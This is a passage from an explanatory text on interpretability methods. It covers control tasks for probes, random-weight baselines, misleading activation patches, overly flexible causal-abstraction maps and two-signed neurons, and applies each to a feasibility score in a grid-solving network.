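Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from that list. There were 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "river" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined

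selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes looked equally good on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

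Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may make it easier to identify each word, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

Later work found problems with the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, which makes memorisation the best strategy and the task unlike natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe of those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.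 The paper's explanation is that activations may still contain information about random tags. Activations that identify a word also determine any label that depends only on that word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This takes more bits when the probe needs a complicated rule or many examples, and the researcher doesn't have to tune the probe to make it selective.

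### Random labels for grids

Control tasks are still a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes them as assigning random labels to inputs. Taken literally, this doesn't work for grids, because each grid appears only once. If every grid has its own random label, any probe will be right on about half of the new grids, however much it can memorise. The random labels have to depend on something that recurs, as words do in text.

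*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses random-label controls for probes with yes-or-no labels. The probes take a hidden state from a language model's chain of thought and predict whether patching it in will recover the answer. States from early in the chain recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they must have detected something besides position.

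For a feasibility score, the number of blocked cells can replace position. In the earlier example of 1,000 grids, 450 of the 500 sparse grids and 50 of the 500 dense ones were solvable, and a score that only counted blocked cells had an AUC of 0.90. We can shuffle the labels among the sparse grids, and separately among the dense ones.

| Score | AUC, real labels | AUC, shuffled labels | Selectivity |
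|---|---|---|---|
| Counts obstacles | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 if solvable, 0 if not | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The shuffle leaves 450 "solvable" labels among the sparse grids and 50 among the dense ones, so the obstacle count predicts the shuffled labels exactly as well as the real ones. The perfect score still has an average AUC of 0.82 on the shuffled labels, because most sparse grids score 1 and most dense grids score 0. Its selectivity is therefore only 0.18. If half the grids at each density were solvable, the same score would have a selectivity of 0.50. A selectivity figure means little without the control's AUC.

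A probe on a single number can memorise almost nothing, because the AUC depends only on the order of the values. The risk of memorising labels grows when a researcher probes many activations at once for feasibility. A linear probe on DSP's average node state has 64 weights and a constant, enough to fit random labels on 65 typical grids without error. The researcher should train it on thousands of grids, train a second probe with the same settings on shuffled labels, and compare the two on new grids.

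### Features of untrained transformers

Random labels test the probe. To test whether a finding depends on what the network learned, researchers can give the network random weights instead.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders fitted to trained and random transformers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will match one recognisable concept. In the main experiments, the list was 64 times as long as the original activations, and 32 latents were active at a time.

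Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A larger language model read examples of text where a latent was active and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent.

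For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The only version that scored close to chance was a trained network in which every token received a new random embedding each time it appeared.

This makes sense if a random transformer still keeps different tokens apart. A latent that is active only on the word "river" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about rivers. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens, a difference the description score didn't measure.

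Results for trained and random networks don't always overlap. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random networks for one-layer language models and for chess. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case because its concepts are already sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

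### A null test for a feasibility score

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, reported regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. At the usual 5% significance level, 200 tests of unrelated quantities will give about 10 false positives.

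The paper repeats the exercise on BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, but it doesn't help in the harder case, where an effect is larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. A random network can pass on a lot of information about its input, such as whether a review contains the word "excellent".

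The paper therefore argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against an explicit alternative, such as the same architecture with random weights. For probing, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made many effects much smaller. Researchers can use other alternatives for narrower questions. For example, they can reinitialise a single block to test whether the finding depends on that block, or use a partly trained network to see when the finding emerged.

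For DSP's score Φ, the test could go like this:

1. Compute the AUC of Φ in the trained network on a set of test grids.
2. Build 99 networks with the same design and random weights, and compute the AUC of Φ in each on the same grids.
3. Replace any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC, for the trained network as well, because the sign of Φ is arbitrary.
4. Count the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one, add 1, and divide by 100.

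The result is a p-value. If no random network matches the trained one, p is 0.01, and if 12 do, it is 0.13.

Some of the random networks could score well, because Φ depends on the average node state, which changes with the share of blocked cells even when the weights are random. If the random Φ rises or falls steadily with that share, its AUC on the 1,000 grids above will be 0.90. An AUC of 0.97 in the trained network would then be only 0.07 higher than what the architecture achieves without training.

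A small p-value wouldn't show that Φ tracks feasibility, because training can also strengthen a weak response to obstacle density. Running the same test on grids with equal numbers of obstacles would rule out that explanation.

Part of the link between NeuroSAT's embeddings and support may exist before training, because the architecture alone makes a literal's first update depend on how many clauses contain it. Repeating the support analysis on a NeuroSAT with random weights would show how much of the link is present without training.

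### Changing the output through a dormant pathway

Interventions can mislead even though, unlike probes, they change what the network does. A large network can contain several pathways that can each produce the same output, and an intervention may use one that plays no part in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens with activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another.

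Their smallest example fits a feasibility score well. Let x be +1 for a feasible grid and −1 for an infeasible one, and suppose that x reaches the output by a direct route. Beside that route is a layer with two units, h₁ and h₂, and the output is

z = x + 2h₂

The first unit always equals x, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would affect the output but is always 0. The layer therefore contributes nothing in an ordinary run, and z is +1 for feasible grids and −1 for infeasible ones. An experimenter runs the network on an infeasible grid and copies in values from a feasible one.

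| Copied from the feasible run | h₁ | h₂ | Output z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| h₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| h₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both units | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only the value along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The value along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, is (h₁ + h₂)/√2. It is −0.71 in the infeasible run and +0.71 in the feasible one, so the patch must raise it by 1.41. This adds 1 to each unit, which moves the layer from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer flips to "feasible" because h₂ is now 1, whereas it is 0 in every ordinary run. The two runs differ only in h₁, which has no effect on the answer.

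Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model's task was to name the person who receives something. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a store, John hands over some milk, and the correct answer is Mary. The researchers used gradient descent to search for a direction that would make the model treat the two names as if they had appeared in the opposite order. They searched first in a layer that earlier work had found contributed little to this task, and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

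| Patched from the other sentence | Reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Whole layer | −8% |
| Direction found in the layer | 46.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, scored the wrong name higher than the right one. The direction in the layer lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that later weights map to zero, as expected from the toy example. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. This problem can easily arise in layers of this kind. This one computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation.

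Anyone who searches DSP's 64-number average node state for a "feasibility direction" needs a control for the part of the direction that the network ignores. The researcher would find the first weight matrix applied to the average, subtract the part of the direction that this matrix sends to zero, and repeat the patch on the same pairs of grids. Replacing Φ doesn't require this control, because a single number has no directions to combine. A second test is to replace the whole average with its value from the feasible grid. If patching the direction flips the answer but replacing the whole average doesn't, the direction probably works through a pathway that ordinary runs don't use.

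The Sokoban edits are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers trained their probes to predict the agent's moves, rather than searching for the vector that changed those moves most.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who helped develop the search method, replied in 2024 that reasonable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

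The toy network shows why the definition is open to dispute. We can describe the layer by its two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, instead of by h₁ and h₂. In an ordinary run, the first diagonal contributes x to the output and the second contributes −x, so they cancel. On this description, the first diagonal does carry feasibility, and the patch flips one of two opposing signals. Both descriptions give the same output for every intervention, so no experiment on this network can distinguish them.

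Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, where rotating the axes can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that real networks are different because such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. They also find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of signals that cancel exactly.

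Whichever side is right about the word "illusion", the layer as a whole does not pass feasibility on to the output in an ordinary run. An effect from patching a direction alone is not enough to show that the direction carries feasibility to the answer.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Patching along a direction tests one variable, while causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a whole algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match within both pairs or within neither. One algorithm first checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the two results.

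To test whether a network works this way, the experimenter runs it on two inputs and uses an invertible function, the alignment map, to translate each hidden state into new variables, one of which should stand for "the first pair matches". The experimenter copies that variable from one run to the other, translates the result back into a hidden state and lets the network finish. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the correct answer, and the method's score is the share of swaps on which the network gives that answer.

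Most studies use a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for the task fits any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
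- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If each input has its own hidden state, a flexible enough map can treat every input as a separate case, like a lookup table. After a swap, the map can translate the new combination into whichever hidden state leads to the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

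In practice, the researchers could often learn such a map. On the task with two pairs, a flexible map reached over 80% agreement on a small network with random weights, compared with about 50% from guessing. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm for this task first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. With a flexible map, it perfectly matched networks with random weights, although these networks couldn't do the task at all. The problem can therefore appear without the fifth assumption.

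For an algorithm that stored the first object and did the rest later, agreement stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most flexible maps were too small.

Linear maps were more informative. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. Agreement under a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map gave nearly perfect agreement from the beginning. But agreement under a linear map was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy, so the linear map too may have produced some of the agreement itself. Choosing a linear map also assumes that the network stores the variables linearly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

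The best control in these experiments was to test the flexible map on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The map no longer worked well, which suggests it was acting as a lookup table for the training names. A map that had found how the network represents word order should work with new names too.

An experimenter could similarly test a claim that DSP's node states carry out a search from S to G. They could fit the map on grids with walls in the left half and test it on grids with walls in the right half, then do the same with another map of the same size on a DSP network with random weights. If agreement on the new walls is high for the trained network and low for the random one, the map has probably found something the network learned. A map of the score Φ alone can overfit much less, because a continuous invertible map of one number can only shift it, stretch it unevenly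 or reverse it, and so can't change which grids' scores fall between which others.

### Two signs, two meanings

Recent work on language models suggests that the two signs of a score can need separate descriptions, though people naturally read them as opposites. Each neuron has two "poles", one for each sign of its activation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata notes that the estimate depends on how weak an activation still counts and on what counts as one job.

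A neuron could therefore have one clear function when its activation is strongly positive and an unrelated one when it is strongly negative, and both poles would count towards the 90%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in a related model have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

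In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the network's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This result doesn't rule out a neuron adding different concepts on different occasions.

In one of their examples, the negative activations of a neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model help produce the name "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active misses this negative pole and doesn't mention John.

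Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that such a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector w, so activations of +6 and −6 add opposite amounts. But the inputs that cause the two activations need not be opposites. The activation is a product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. If the gate is 3, the other number can make the activation +6 or −6, but if the gate is near 0, the activation is near 0 whatever the other number is. An activation near 0 can therefore mean that the neuron doesn't apply to the input rather than that the evidence is evenly balanced.

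Researchers disagree somewhat about how well neurons serve as units for explaining a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction may therefore take more neurons in a larger model, even if each pole of a neuron has a clear function.

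Descriptions of neurons also need the random-network control. Tigges and colleagues report that a language model given a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that a network with random weights might also get a high score. Tigges and colleagues' stronger evidence is that activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. A random network couldn't produce the same result because it has no useful predictions to damage.

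The parallel is only suggestive, since Φ isn't a neuron in a language model. But different rules contribute to Φ, and one could raise it when the cells around S and G are open while another lowers it when walls enclose S. A high Φ would then mean "open surroundings" and a low Φ would mean "S is trapped", which aren't opposites. NeuroSAT's votes have a similar asymmetry. Strong positive votes usually mean that it has found a solution, while weak negative votes mean only that it hasn't.

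An experimenter could test this by splitting the grids at the value of Φ where the classifier's answer usually changes, since zero may be arbitrary. They could then check, within each half, which properties best predict how far Φ lies from that value, such as obstacle density, the distance between S and G, or the size of the pocket around S. If Φ measures one quantity throughout its range, the same property should be the best predictor in both halves. Switching off one rule at a time in the trained network would then show whether the same rules produce the high and low scores.
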